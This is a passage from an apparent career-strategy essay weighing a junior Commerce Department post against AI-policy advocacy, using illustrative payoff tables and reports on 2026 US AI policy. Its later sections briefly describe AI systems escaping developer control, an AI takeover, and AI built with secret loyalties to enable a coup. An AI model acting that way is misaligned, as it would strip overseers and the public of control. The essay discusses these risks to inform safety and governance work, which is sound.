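Some evidence suggests that the White House wanted specialists too. Commerce's AI testing centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A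 junior specialist there may have better access to the White House than a much more senior official elsewhere in Commerce, though this would make the centre somewhat less independent.

### Multiplying the chances

A simple model helps to compare posts:

**expected influence from windows per year = chance of a window × chance of being in a relevant post × effect**

A post is relevant if its holder can affect the decision and knows enough to do so. The table gives the effect as a multiple of a new analyst's influence in an ordinary year. All its figures are illustrative.

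| Person | Chance of a window each year | Chance of being in a relevant post | Effect | Expected influence per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst processing chip licences | 25% | 5% | 20 | 0.25 |
| Analyst drafting chip rules | 25% | 25% | 20 | 1.25 |
| Senior official | 25% | 50% | 200 | 25 |

Policy windows are worth more than the rest of the year's work for the analyst who drafts rules, but only a quarter as much as ordinary work for the one who processes licences, though the two may have the same pay, rank and length of service.

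For a newcomer, the senior official's 25 shrinks when multiplied by the chance of becoming senior before transformative AI arrives. That chance is 2.4% on Kokotajlo's March forecast and about 5.5% on Ord's, which gives 0.6 and about 1.4. On Kokotajlo's forecast, a year in the rule-drafting job is therefore worth about twice as much as a year of possible seniority, and on Ord's it is worth slightly less. Both comparisons leave out a small discount for the chance that AI arrives before the junior analyst can act.

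Time spent learning the job matters more than these averages suggest. With a 25% chance of a window each year, the chance of at least one in 2027 or 2028 is 44%. If the analyst needs all of 2027 to become useful, the chance of a window they can use in those two years falls to 25%.

Most people who plan around policy windows will miss them. If different offices matter each time, the analyst who drafts rules has about a 23% chance of using at least one window in four years. It is therefore safer to choose a job whose ordinary work is worth doing.

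Policy windows alone don't make the Commerce offer better than the advocacy job in the earlier comparison. If the analyst's chance of a senior post stays at one in ten, adding 1.25 to the analyst's influence before 2029 raises the payoff to 3.88 on importance alone and 2.96 with leverage included, compared with 4 for the advocate. With leverage included, the analyst would need about a 72% chance of a window each year before 2029 to match the advocate, even if the advocate gained nothing from windows.

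A rate that high is conceivable. According to the August essay, windows may now open as often as once a month. But many of those windows would be small, with an effect well below 20, and some would open in offices the analyst has never dealt with.

### Why readiness may not be enough

Nobody knew in advance that Coxon's warning would spread. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that others had given similar warnings before. Geoffrey Hinton, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, all prominent AI researchers, had raised concerns since 2023 without getting a federal law. This unpredictability makes it risky to take a one-year post in the hope of a crisis, but it is less of a problem for a career civil servant, who can stay through several windows and administrations.

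It is also hard to know which office will matter. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as newly influential, while Sacks had stepped back from daily work and two other advisers were preparing to leave. By October, Clayton was in charge. A newcomer who picked an office in June for its boss could easily have picked the wrong one.

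Commerce was involved throughout, though. Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic in June, the department was managing voluntary reviews of the leading models by the autumn, and the White House was paying attention to its testing centre in November. This counts in favour of the Commerce offer, provided the job is in one of the few offices that handle AI.

Even a well-placed official can be overruled by someone who can call the president directly. Trump scrapped an executive order on AI on 21 May after a last-minute call from Sacks, who was no longer AI czar, according to TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026). Gold (2026) reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* that the idea for September's accord came from a conversation involving Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. Outside groups with finished drafts may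 also supply text as quickly as staff can, which would reduce the advantage of already being in government.

A window can make bad policy easier to pass as well. In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht expects human-level AI to disrupt jobs and international relations, making governments receptive to drastic measures, some prudent and some potentially disastrous. A shock might also come too late for governments to build the capacity to act. Leicht doubts that detailed plans for superintelligence are worth writing today, because nobody knows enough about the systems or the risks, and he thinks much of the work so far has turned out not to apply.

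In 2001, the Justice Department's lawyers already knew which powers they wanted. Anyone who hopes to repeat what they did faces a serious problem with AI, because rules for future systems may be obsolete before a window opens. Modest provisions are probably safer to prepare. An expiry date, a reporting requirement or a clear definition can improve a rushed bill even if its drafters have misjudged the technology, and a junior staffer can prepare the wording in advance.

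Leicht would rather prepare by helping governments understand AI, including by having informed people take government posts. His objection to relying on crises therefore also supports pursuing a policy career, as long as the person does useful work before a crisis comes.

The next window might come soon. A speaker on ChinaTalk's *How AI becomes a political crisis* predicted that politicians would wait to see how much voters cared about AI in the midterms, then feel they had to pass something in 2027. If so, an analyst who joins Commerce in January would have a few months at most to learn the job, while an equally new advocate might already have sent a senator a memo.

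## Keeping options open when the arrival date is unknown

The 24-year-old has to choose between Commerce and the advocacy group without knowing whether transformative AI is two years away or twenty. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that people in this position should plan for a wide range of dates instead of trying to decide whether timelines are short or long.

### Why a plan shouldn't rest on one date

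Ord favors a wide distribution partly because informed forecasters continue to disagree. They come from different fields, so nobody is in a good position to judge all of their evidence.

His other reason is that forecasters known for short timelines often have wide distributions. In March 2026 the most likely year in Kokotajlo's forecast was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

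Planning for one date ignores most of that range. In Kokotajlo's forecast, transformative AI is most likely to arrive in the next presidential term, but someone who planned only for that term would still have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one. They would be unprepared if transformative AI came sooner and would waste the extra time if it came later.

Ord also warns officials not to pick a convenient date just because the real one is uncertain. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he imagines a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts soon, and should also start building earthworks to divert the lava.

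People who accept all this can still disagree about how much weight to give other forecasters. In a footnote to his reply to Ord, Greenblatt wrote that deferring to others makes his distribution a bit wider and its median later, but makes little difference. Even METR's report on Anthropic doesn't rule out the 2030s.

### When slow work is worth the risk

Ord groups rising through government with other slow projects, such as founding a research field or writing a book. His own example is Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to give much of their income to help those in poor countries. More than 10,000 people have joined in 17 years. If a slow project would achieve ten times as much as the faster alternative, it is still worth five times as much on average when there is a 50% chance that AI arrives first.

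Ord thinks people avoid such projects partly because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AI arrived just before the project paid off. But feeling that regret wouldn't show that the choice was wrong. In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, the transcript of the same interview, he applies this reasoning to government. He calls a plan with perhaps a 50% chance of leading to a senior AI policy post by 2035 "very reasonable".

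The 50% is optimistic for a newcomer, since 10% seems a reasonable guess even for a strong candidate. Ord's example better fits someone already rising quickly, and he mentions people whose odds are unusually good because they have already spent time on the path.

Benjamin Todd made a similar argument to Qureshi (2026), who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours in May. According to the 80,000 Hours transcript, he guessed that someone who has spent ten years working their way up to an influential government position might be able to help 10 to 100 times as much as a new graduate. But that describes the people who succeed. If one entrant in ten gets there and the rest stay at a newcomer's level, the average is about 2 to 11 times as much. Multiplying by the chance that AI arrives after January 2037 gives roughly 1 to 6 times on Ord's forecast and 0.5 to 2.6 times on Kokotajlo's from March. The climb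 therefore looks worthwhile on Ord's forecast, and on Kokotajlo's only if senior officials have a very large advantage. (This ignores the extra leverage of work on short timelines.)

An older paper explains which kinds of work should come early. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), described several ways in which the value of work depends on its date:

- **Nearsightedness:** the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what will help. Ord thought that specific research done decades ahead could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.
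- **Course setting:** if people are heading in the wrong direction, correcting them early does more good.
- **Self-improvement:** lasting gains in ability, such as an education or political influence, are worth more early because there is more time to use them.
- **Growth:** early work can bring in money or people who then do more work later.

He concluded that people should build general-purpose resources early and leave most direct work until later. He counted political influence among these resources because people can apply it to whatever turns out to matter.

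This reasoning favoured government careers in 2014, when Ord expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. If transformative AI is two years away, the same reasoning favours direct work, because there is little time to use any new influence. The paper therefore can't settle the choice between Commerce and the advocacy group for someone who thinks both timelines are plausible.

A government post is also an imperfect fit for Ord's idea of self-improvement, which he limited to lasting gains that need little upkeep. A political appointee can lose most of their influence in one election.

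Ord added a more tentative point about work that has to happen in stages, like building a skyscraper one storey at a time. Policy careers are partly like this. A field that wants experienced senior officials in 2037 can't produce them by hiring many graduates in 2035, although lateral entry can fill some of the gap.

The Global Priorities Project originally published the paper. Twelve years later, a curator at the Effective Altruism Forum promoted it again and asked whether the field should have spent more of that time building funding, power and general expertise. One commenter thought the field still lacked the talent and power needed to tackle big problems.

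### What a two-year fellowship is worth

A fellowship seems like a natural compromise because it lets someone start in government without committing to stay. The example below uses invented payoffs to show when this compromise is worthwhile. It assumes that transformative AI is equally likely to arrive soon or late, and the payoffs already include any extra leverage from short timelines.

| Plan | AI arrives soon | AI arrives late | Average |
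|---|---|---|---|
| Fast work outside government | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Committed ladder career | 1 | 12 | 6.5 |
| Fellowship, then stay in government | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Fellowship, then leave | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Fellowship, then choose after a reliable signal | 4 | 10 | 7 |

If the fellow gets a reliable signal before the two years are up, they leave if AI is coming soon and stay otherwise. The fellowship then averages 7 and is the best plan. Without a signal, the fellow's best choice is to stay, which averages 6, less than the ladder. The signal therefore adds 1 point to the fellowship's average.

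Without a signal, the ladder is best if the probability of early arrival is below about 55% and outside work is best above that, so the fellowship is never the best plan. With a reliable signal, the fellowship is best when the probability is between 40% and 67%. People who are already fairly sure of the date gain little from waiting to find out.

Real signals are sometimes wrong. If the signal is equally accurate in both cases, it has to be right about 86% of the time for the fellowship to beat the ladder. If it is right less than 71% of the time, the fellow should ignore it and stay in government.

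The example also assumes that people on the ladder stay on it, but civil servants can resign. Suppose an analyst at Commerce gets the same reliable signal and leaves if AI is coming soon. If leaving is worth more than 2 in that case, the analyst's average is above 7, which is higher than the fellow's. So the fellowship has an advantage only if it makes leaving easier or provides better contacts than an ordinary job.

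### Whether the signal will come in time

Ord thinks the uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive is very unlikely to be resolved until it is upon us, when it will be too late for all but the bluntest responses. Forecasts from the last two years support his view. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, recounts that predicted dates moved earlier in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models. In the second half of the year, they moved later than they had been before those models came out.

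By the time he published that account, opinion was already changing again. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, gives the example of the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and reversed his view two months later. Someone who began a two-year fellowship in January 2025 would have had good reason to leave that spring, good reason to stay that autumn, and good reason to leave once more in 2026.

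Two years without transformative AI would also be weak evidence that it is far away. On Kokotajlo's March forecast, if transformative AI hasn't arrived by January 2029, the chance that it arrives in the following four years rises from 35% to 49% (0.35/0.72). A fellow who started in January 2027 would finish at that point and face almost exactly the even odds assumed in the example. On Ord's forecast, a two-year wait would move the median only from 2038 to about 2040.

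A clear signal is more likely if AI comes soon. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and the fellow would probably hear about it. But leaving then might be worth much less than 4, because the fellow would have to find a new job while companies and governments were making some of the most important decisions.

The fellow is much more likely to learn whether government suits them. Suppose the payoff of 10 for staying when AI comes late is an average over two equally common groups: 16 for people who turn out to be good at government and 4 for those who don't. The first group should stay, which pays an average of 9 across both arrival dates, and the second should leave, which pays an average of 4.5. The fellowship is then worth 6.75, slightly more than the committed ladder career, even though the fellow has learned nothing about AI.

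### What someone can take out of government

How much a person loses by leaving government depends on what they can use elsewhere. Knowledge of procedure probably transfers well. An analyst who has followed an export rule from first draft to publication knows who can block such a rule and which objections officials take seriously. An advocacy group or a company could use that knowledge immediately.

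Contacts transfer too, but they lose value as people change jobs. Someone who knows only the current political appointees may have few useful contacts left in government after the next change of administration. Friendships with career staff and committee specialists are likely to last longer.

Drafting is useful almost anywhere in policy, though AI may reduce its value. Todd told Qureshi that people should invest in skills that are hard for AI to automate fully, including social skills and judgement in messy situations. Writing clear text to a detailed specification is probably easier to automate than judging which compromise two agencies will accept.

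Party affiliation is harder to leave behind, because a record with one party can rule a person out of jobs under the other. On Kokotajlo's March forecast, transformative AI has a 28% chance of arriving during the current presidential term. If each party has an even chance of winning each future presidential election, the Republicans have a 64% chance of holding the White House when it arrives (28% plus half of the remaining 72%), and the Democrats have a 36% chance. On Ord's forecast, the figures are about 55% and 45%.

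A Republican connection is a large advantage if transformative AI arrives before 2029, but a much smaller one if it arrives in the 2030s. Ord therefore advises people who take long timelines seriously to be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever is in power. A career civil servant avoids most of the risk of being tied to one party.

Narrow procedural skill can also tie someone to one employer. An analyst who spends years mastering a single licensing system becomes valuable to Commerce and to companies that need licences, but to few others. That knowledge may become obsolete if the export controls change. The rule-drafting job at Commerce is safer than the licence-processing one because the analyst would learn how officials make decisions as well as how one system works.

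### One person's hedge and a field's division of labour

According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord thinks somebody in the field should be working on each plausible timeframe, but individuals don't each need to hedge against all of them.

In the worked example, a person who splits their time equally between outside work and the ladder gets 3.5 if AI comes soon and 9 if it comes late. The average is 6.25, which is less than the ladder alone gives. That estimate is generous, because a half-time official would probably struggle to win promotion. A field can hedge without this problem by having some people specialise in outside work and others in climbing the ladder.

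A field can do worse if everyone chooses the plan with the highest individual average. Suppose the field has 100 people and, as in Cotton-Barratt's first model, the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total work. If all 100 climb the ladder, they produce 1,200 units of work if AI comes late but only 100 if it comes soon. That gives the same average chance of success as about 350 units in both cases, which is less than the 600 units they would produce in both cases by working outside.

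The best division is 10 people on the ladder and 90 outside. It produces 550 units if AI comes soon and 660 if it comes late, which is only slightly better than having everyone outside. If nobody is on the ladder, the next person adds about 8% more by choosing it. Once more than about a tenth of the field is on the ladder, the next person adds more outside.

These proportions depend on the invented payoffs, but they show why advice that is right for one reader can be wrong if a thousand people follow it. An individual needs to know what other people are already doing, and that is hard to find out. Ord suspects that specialists in AI risk may be betting on early AI rather than just hedging against it, but he isn't sure, because it is hard to see the full range of their work. He is more confident that governments, academics and civil society do too little to prepare for early arrival.

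The 24-year-old therefore can't work out whether the field needs one more civil servant, but they can compare themselves with others who might take the job. Someone with an offer to draft chip rules and a good chance of promotion is a better candidate for one of the ten places on the ladder than someone who would take any federal job because transformative AI might arrive late.

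## How much governments decide while transformative AI is being built

An official who drafts chip rules has influence only if those rules change what AI companies do. In 2025 and 2026 the US government changed a good deal of what they did, mostly through the president and a few agencies, and often by asking companies to act instead of ordering them to. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by late October 2026, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, and three states had written their own safety rules for the most advanced models.

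### The federal government's powers

The Department of Commerce can block sales of advanced technology to foreign buyers if the sales threaten national security. *The US AI policy landscape* describes how presidents have changed their use of this power. The first Trump administration mainly blacklisted particular Chinese companies, such as Huawei. Biden restricted whole categories of advanced chips, and Trump rolled back those broad controls in 2025. Export controls can affect a leading AI company within hours, as the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic showed, but the next president may reverse the controls an analyst worked on.

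Buying AI gives the government influence over the companies that sell it. Federal departments spent about $11 billion on autonomous military applications in 2024, according to the same guide. But a supplier can refuse the government's terms. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth criticised Anthropic at a Senate hearing for refusing to "accept our terms of service", according to techyes' *Anthropic* (2026). Procurement probably gives officials more say over how the military uses AI than over how companies train the next model.

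No federal law requires a licence to train or release a model, but the government tests some models before release. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI security that calls for working "collaboratively with the private sector", according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). A voluntary framework that followed in August lets companies submit advanced models for testing up to 30 days before public release. The threshold for which models qualify is classified, according to Goryachev's *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026).

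The real system may be much stricter. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". If he is right, the United States already has something close to secret licensing. But he doesn't name the models or explain what would have happened if a company had refused, so it is hard to know how much power the reviewers have.

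Presidents can also declare emergencies or interpret old laws in new ways, though courts sometimes overrule them. The administration hasn't needed to do either to get companies to cooperate on AI safety, as events in the autumn of 2026 showed.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Trump and leaders from six companies signed the two-page accord on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have four layers of control:

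1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the others and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, although according to its text, some of the measures might eventually become law.

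The accord had no dates until early December, when the companies met the president's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company then promised. By 31 December 2026, each company will form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

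A company can easily keep these promises on paper by hiring an auditor and giving it little to examine. The companies also have much influence over the standards, because they agreed to meet regularly to develop them. Still, a few officials got six competitors to accept the same deadlines within ten weeks of the signing, which Congress had not done.

But the promises may not last. Biden obtained voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024 (The White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*, 2024). His executive order of October 2023 built on those commitments, but AGORA now lists it as defunct (*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*). A future president could lose interest in Trump's accord just as quickly.

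### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that are harder to abandon. The laws largely follow the same template, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) considers them an emerging national standard in practice.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enacted | September 2025 | December 2025, later amended | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with framework and audit rules from January 2028 |
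| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Required |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Private lawsuits | Whistleblowers can sue over retaliation | Barred | Barred |

The frameworks explain how a company plans to manage catastrophic risks. According to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026), Illinois defines these as incidents in which a model contributes to mass casualties or property damage by helping with weapons, attacking autonomously or escaping its developer's control.

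None of these state laws lets a state forbid a dangerous model. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to federal securities rules, which make companies disclose information and leave the public to judge it. The Illinois audits check whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. California and New York don't yet have a clear way to verify even that. New York dropped an audit requirement from its law after months of negotiation heavily influenced by the industry.

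The penalties are also small. New York's law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or less than 0.2% of revenue.

The audit rules may come too late as well. They start in January 2028, while Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. The accord should put external auditors in place a year earlier, but no one would be legally required to let them do a thorough job.

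Washington could also override the states. Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, but by June 2026 the White House had given no sign that it had sued a state or withheld money, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*. By October, Colorado's AI law was being contested in court.

In June, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, it would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Such a trade could give the country stronger audits than any state has, but a freeze without the audits would remove most of the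 binding rules just when forecasters expect AI research to speed up.

### The pause in cryptography research

The best evidence of federal power over AI research concerns encryption, which protects bank transfers, private messages and government secrets. Over the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption, and the administration asked them to pause. VandeHei reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

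On 2 December the NSA and two other federal bodies jointly announced that American companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use, and said there was no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice that day, the NSA described the discoveries as "a significant threat", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

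Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement three days later (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods. They did not announce a pause, and they endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

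The statement suggested that work was continuing, but on 7 December two anonymous sources told Reuters that all three companies had paused. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), which carried the story, reports that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google had effectively stopped in November. VandeHei was less sure that everyone had complied. The companies haven't confirmed the details, but OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to make decisions about research into code-breaking.

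The NSA is considering stricter rules that could require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, give the agency a first look at significant findings, and limit how ordinary customers can use AI for cryptography. Reuters couldn't establish whether the rules would be legally binding or who would enforce them.

If the sources are right, officials at a security agency had enough influence to stop cryptography research at three of the world's leading AI companies without a new law. That doesn't mean they could stop AI research as a whole by asking. Cryptography is a small part of what these companies do, and Altman called it a special case because the government has such a strong interest in it. A pause in building better models would cost the companies far more, so they would have much more reason to refuse.

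Even the narrow pause set Anthropic back nearly two months, according to one of the Reuters sources, who also said that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese researchers kept working, the pause could have used up about two-thirds of that lead in this field.

### Other governments

China comes closer to licensing AI than any US state does, because companies must register many public AI services with its internet regulator. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover, a much larger penalty than New York's. These fines can also apply to American companies that offer their models in Europe. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models before release, but it depends on companies' cooperation and has no power to block a release.

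Neither can easily decide what a company does with a model inside an American data centre. An agreement between the United States and China would matter most for that. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published by Kokotajlo's group in July 2026, proposes one. Each government would regulate its own companies and let the other verify what those companies were doing, so that superintelligence arrived around 2040 after a decade of slower and more open research. The group estimates that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare to each other, and that the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

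The group gives this plan, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance, but it would need many officials. Kokotajlo imagines hundreds of people in each government in constant contact, as American and Soviet staff were during the Second World War. Someone who joined Commerce in 2027 and learned how to track chips could be very useful.

### Will governments take control?

Some people expect governments to take over AI development as it becomes a matter of national security. In the best-known version of this prediction, *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast some form of US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought the government would not leave superintelligence to a start-up.

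A takeover could also happen without public ownership. In one ending of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing private industry, to shut down the trailing companies' AGI projects and sell most of their computing power to the leader. Plan A involves even less public ownership, with companies still building AI under strict public supervision.

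Leicht argues that a capable state could influence how companies build superintelligence, who builds it and whether anyone does, because advanced AI needs so many chips and so much electricity that it is hard to hide. He also warns that nationalising AI in a hurry could entrench the power of a few people. Nationalisation would give officials more influence, but the outcome might be worse.

The NSA's plans are a step towards this kind of control, since the government would decide who may do certain research. Most other federal policy favors less control. According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), Trump wants companies to police themselves, and Vice President Vance prefers working with them to regulating them.

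A second possibility is that companies move too fast for governments. One reason to expect this is that, as Leicht fears, a shock may come too late for governments to prepare. The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian thinks the NSA's proposed rules will fail for a different reason: foreign companies can do whatever research Americans can't. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters.

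The August testing framework has a weakness of this kind. It applies before public release, but a company can use a new model to speed up its own research months earlier, so the model may have helped build its successor by the time officials test it. The accord does cover training, but it relies on the company's own controls.

The third view is that governments will matter, but only through a few offices close to the president. *The US AI policy landscape* supports this view, noting that the White House is one of the only places in government that could respond to an AI crisis within hours, and that power has been shifting from Congress to the executive branch for decades. VandeHei adds that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the leading models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis. He thinks the agency's hidden role almost certainly helped Jay Clayton,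 the intelligence director, become head of the AI task force.

This view fits the events of 2026 best. The executive branch obtained the accord, set up the testing framework and asked for the cryptography pause, while Congress debated drafts. But 80,000 Hours doesn't conclude that only these offices matter, since big, lasting changes usually need Congress. A future president who wanted to license AI companies openly and expected them to sue would be in a much stronger position with a law authorizing it.

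### Where each view would send a newcomer

The table below shows how these views differ in their implications for the 24-year-old. It starts from the comparison in which the Commerce analyst has a one in ten chance of reaching a senior post, and includes Levin's leverage multipliers. If there is no change in who holds power, the advocate comes out ahead by 4 to 2.41. Each row then doubles or halves a person's influence from 2029 onwards. These amounts are illustrative.

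| View | Analyst's influence from 2029 | Advocate's influence from 2029 | Analyst's payoff | Advocate's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government takes control | Doubles | Halves | 4.38 | 2.88 |
| Companies outrun governments | Halves | Halves | 1.42 | 2.88 |
| A few executive offices decide | Doubles in one of those offices, halves elsewhere | Halves | 4.38 or 1.42 | 2.88 |

The advocate loses influence in every row because the job is to persuade senators. A secret government project would exclude most outsiders, and a senator who can't control the companies can do little for an advocate. Halving the advocate's influence may be too harsh if a few executive offices decide. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Trump said the task force would consult public interest groups.

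If the government takes control, the analyst should try to have a government job before then. A security clearance would be especially valuable. The NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre are good places to start, because the companies reported their cryptography findings to both.

If companies move faster than governments, neither job is a good choice. The newcomer might do better at an AI company or at one of the auditors that the six signatories have promised to hire. Someone unsure about this could still work on audit rules in government, because they would learn skills that auditors need.

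If a few executive offices make the decisions, which office someone works in matters more than whether they choose government or advocacy. Using the table's figures, the analyst needs about a 49% chance of working in one of those offices to match the advocate. The White House is the obvious target, but it has only about 2,000 staff, so it is hard to get a first job there. The NSA is much larger, with tens of thousands of military personnel, civilians and contractors at its headquarters.

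The Commerce Department is harder to judge. It has historically controlled exports of American cryptography, but the NSA led the response in 2026. The offer is still strongest if the job is in the chip-control office or the testing centre.

Working for Congress or a state government makes more sense for someone who expects transformative AI to arrive later, because laws take time to pass but are harder to undo than an accord. State jobs may also be undervalued. Illinois and New York bar private lawsuits under their AI laws, so a handful of government lawyers will largely decide how strictly to enforce those laws. A young lawyer working for either state could have more influence over the leading AI companies than one in a junior federal post, unless Congress overrides the state laws first.

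Before accepting a job at the Commerce Department, a 24-year-old should ask whether it comes with a security clearance and whether anyone in the office sees AI models before their release.

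## What a government career is worth after transformative AI

In the comparison between Commerce and the advocacy group, most of the analyst's influence at Commerce comes after 2036. The argument that promotion in government is too slow rests on the assumption that influence after transformative AI is worth little. If that assumption is wrong, the Commerce job looks much better.

Influence gained after transformative AI arrives is valuable only if governments still make important decisions and senior officials still have a say in them. A government could remain powerful while AI systems do nearly all the work its officials do now, leaving senior officials with little influence.

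### What people would still have to decide

Greenblatt's estimates place 40% of decision importance after 2036. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) offers one reason so much might still be undecided by then. It estimates that once AI matches human researchers, a century's worth of technological progress within a decade is likely unless countries agree to slow down. Allowing for slow experiments and scarce equipment, that would require AI research effort to grow about 10,000-fold over the decade. The paper's cautious projection is 10 million-fold growth.

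If technology advanced ten times as fast as it does now, a president's four-year term would see about 40 years of technological change at today's pace, and a rule that took two years to write would be 20 years out of date. Governments would have to decide questions such as how to control new weapons, who may claim resources in space, and how to treat digital minds that might deserve moral consideration.

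Governments would also have to decide who benefits if AI does most of the work. Dean Ball is open to giving households a share in AI companies, according to The Cognitive Revolution. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI use, recommends a "token tax".

Legislators would also have to settle the legal status of AI systems, including who pays when an AI agent causes harm. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes doing this through legal entities called A-corps. It answers the objection that A-corps would speed up people's loss of power to AI by arguing that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. That assumes elections will still give people power, which is part of what is in doubt.

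Arms control could also continue for decades. Ball told 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that human oversight of automated weapons seemed the most promising area for international agreement. He expected connecting all the military's equipment to a common system to take 15 to 20 years, maybe more.

However, some late decisions depend on early work. *Position* recommends passing the token tax before governments lose their reason to look after citizens, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats agreements to share power as feasible only if people prepare them in advance. By the time an official becomes senior in 2037, others might have settled both questions.

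### How governments could stop deciding

An AI takeover is the simplest way a government career could lose its value. If AI systems take control and pursue their own goals, neither a senior government post nor a job in advocacy will be worth anything for this purpose.

People could also use AI to seize power from other people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Advanced AI could remove that check in three ways:

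- A head of state could replace government staff with AI systems that obey only the head of state.
- The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that the military later uses.
- A few executives or officials could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to design weapons or plan a coup.

In one of Forethought's coup scenarios, a popular president orders AI systems installed throughout the executive branch. Some officials resign in protest, but the president continues and replaces the remaining staff too. Resigning is normally one of the strongest protests an official can make, but here it achieves little because the president would have replaced those officials anyway. Supporting the coup wouldn't make a senior official safe either, because the new ruler could later replace even close allies with AI.

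Forethought recommends safeguards such as buying military AI from several suppliers and ensuring that nobody can direct enough of it to stage a coup. These safeguards have to be in place before AI can meaningfully help with a coup. A procurement official in 2028 might therefore do more to prevent one than a much more senior official in 2038.

In work for Forethought, Taylor and MacAskill estimated the risk of extreme concentration of power, counting only cases in which fewer than 20 people control nearly all resources. They also worry about power concentrating in a group of about 100. Very few career officials would belong to either group.

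A government could lose its power without a coup. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) use the economists Acemoglu and Robinson's idea that free societies live in a "narrow corridor" between a state that is too strong and one that is too weak. AGI could push a society out of that corridor by making the state either too strong or too weak.

On one side is a "despotic Leviathan", a state that uses AI to watch and control its citizens. It might not need new laws to do this. As Ball told the political scientist Yascha Mounk, AI has made expert attention much cheaper, so a government can analyse far more information about people under existing rules.

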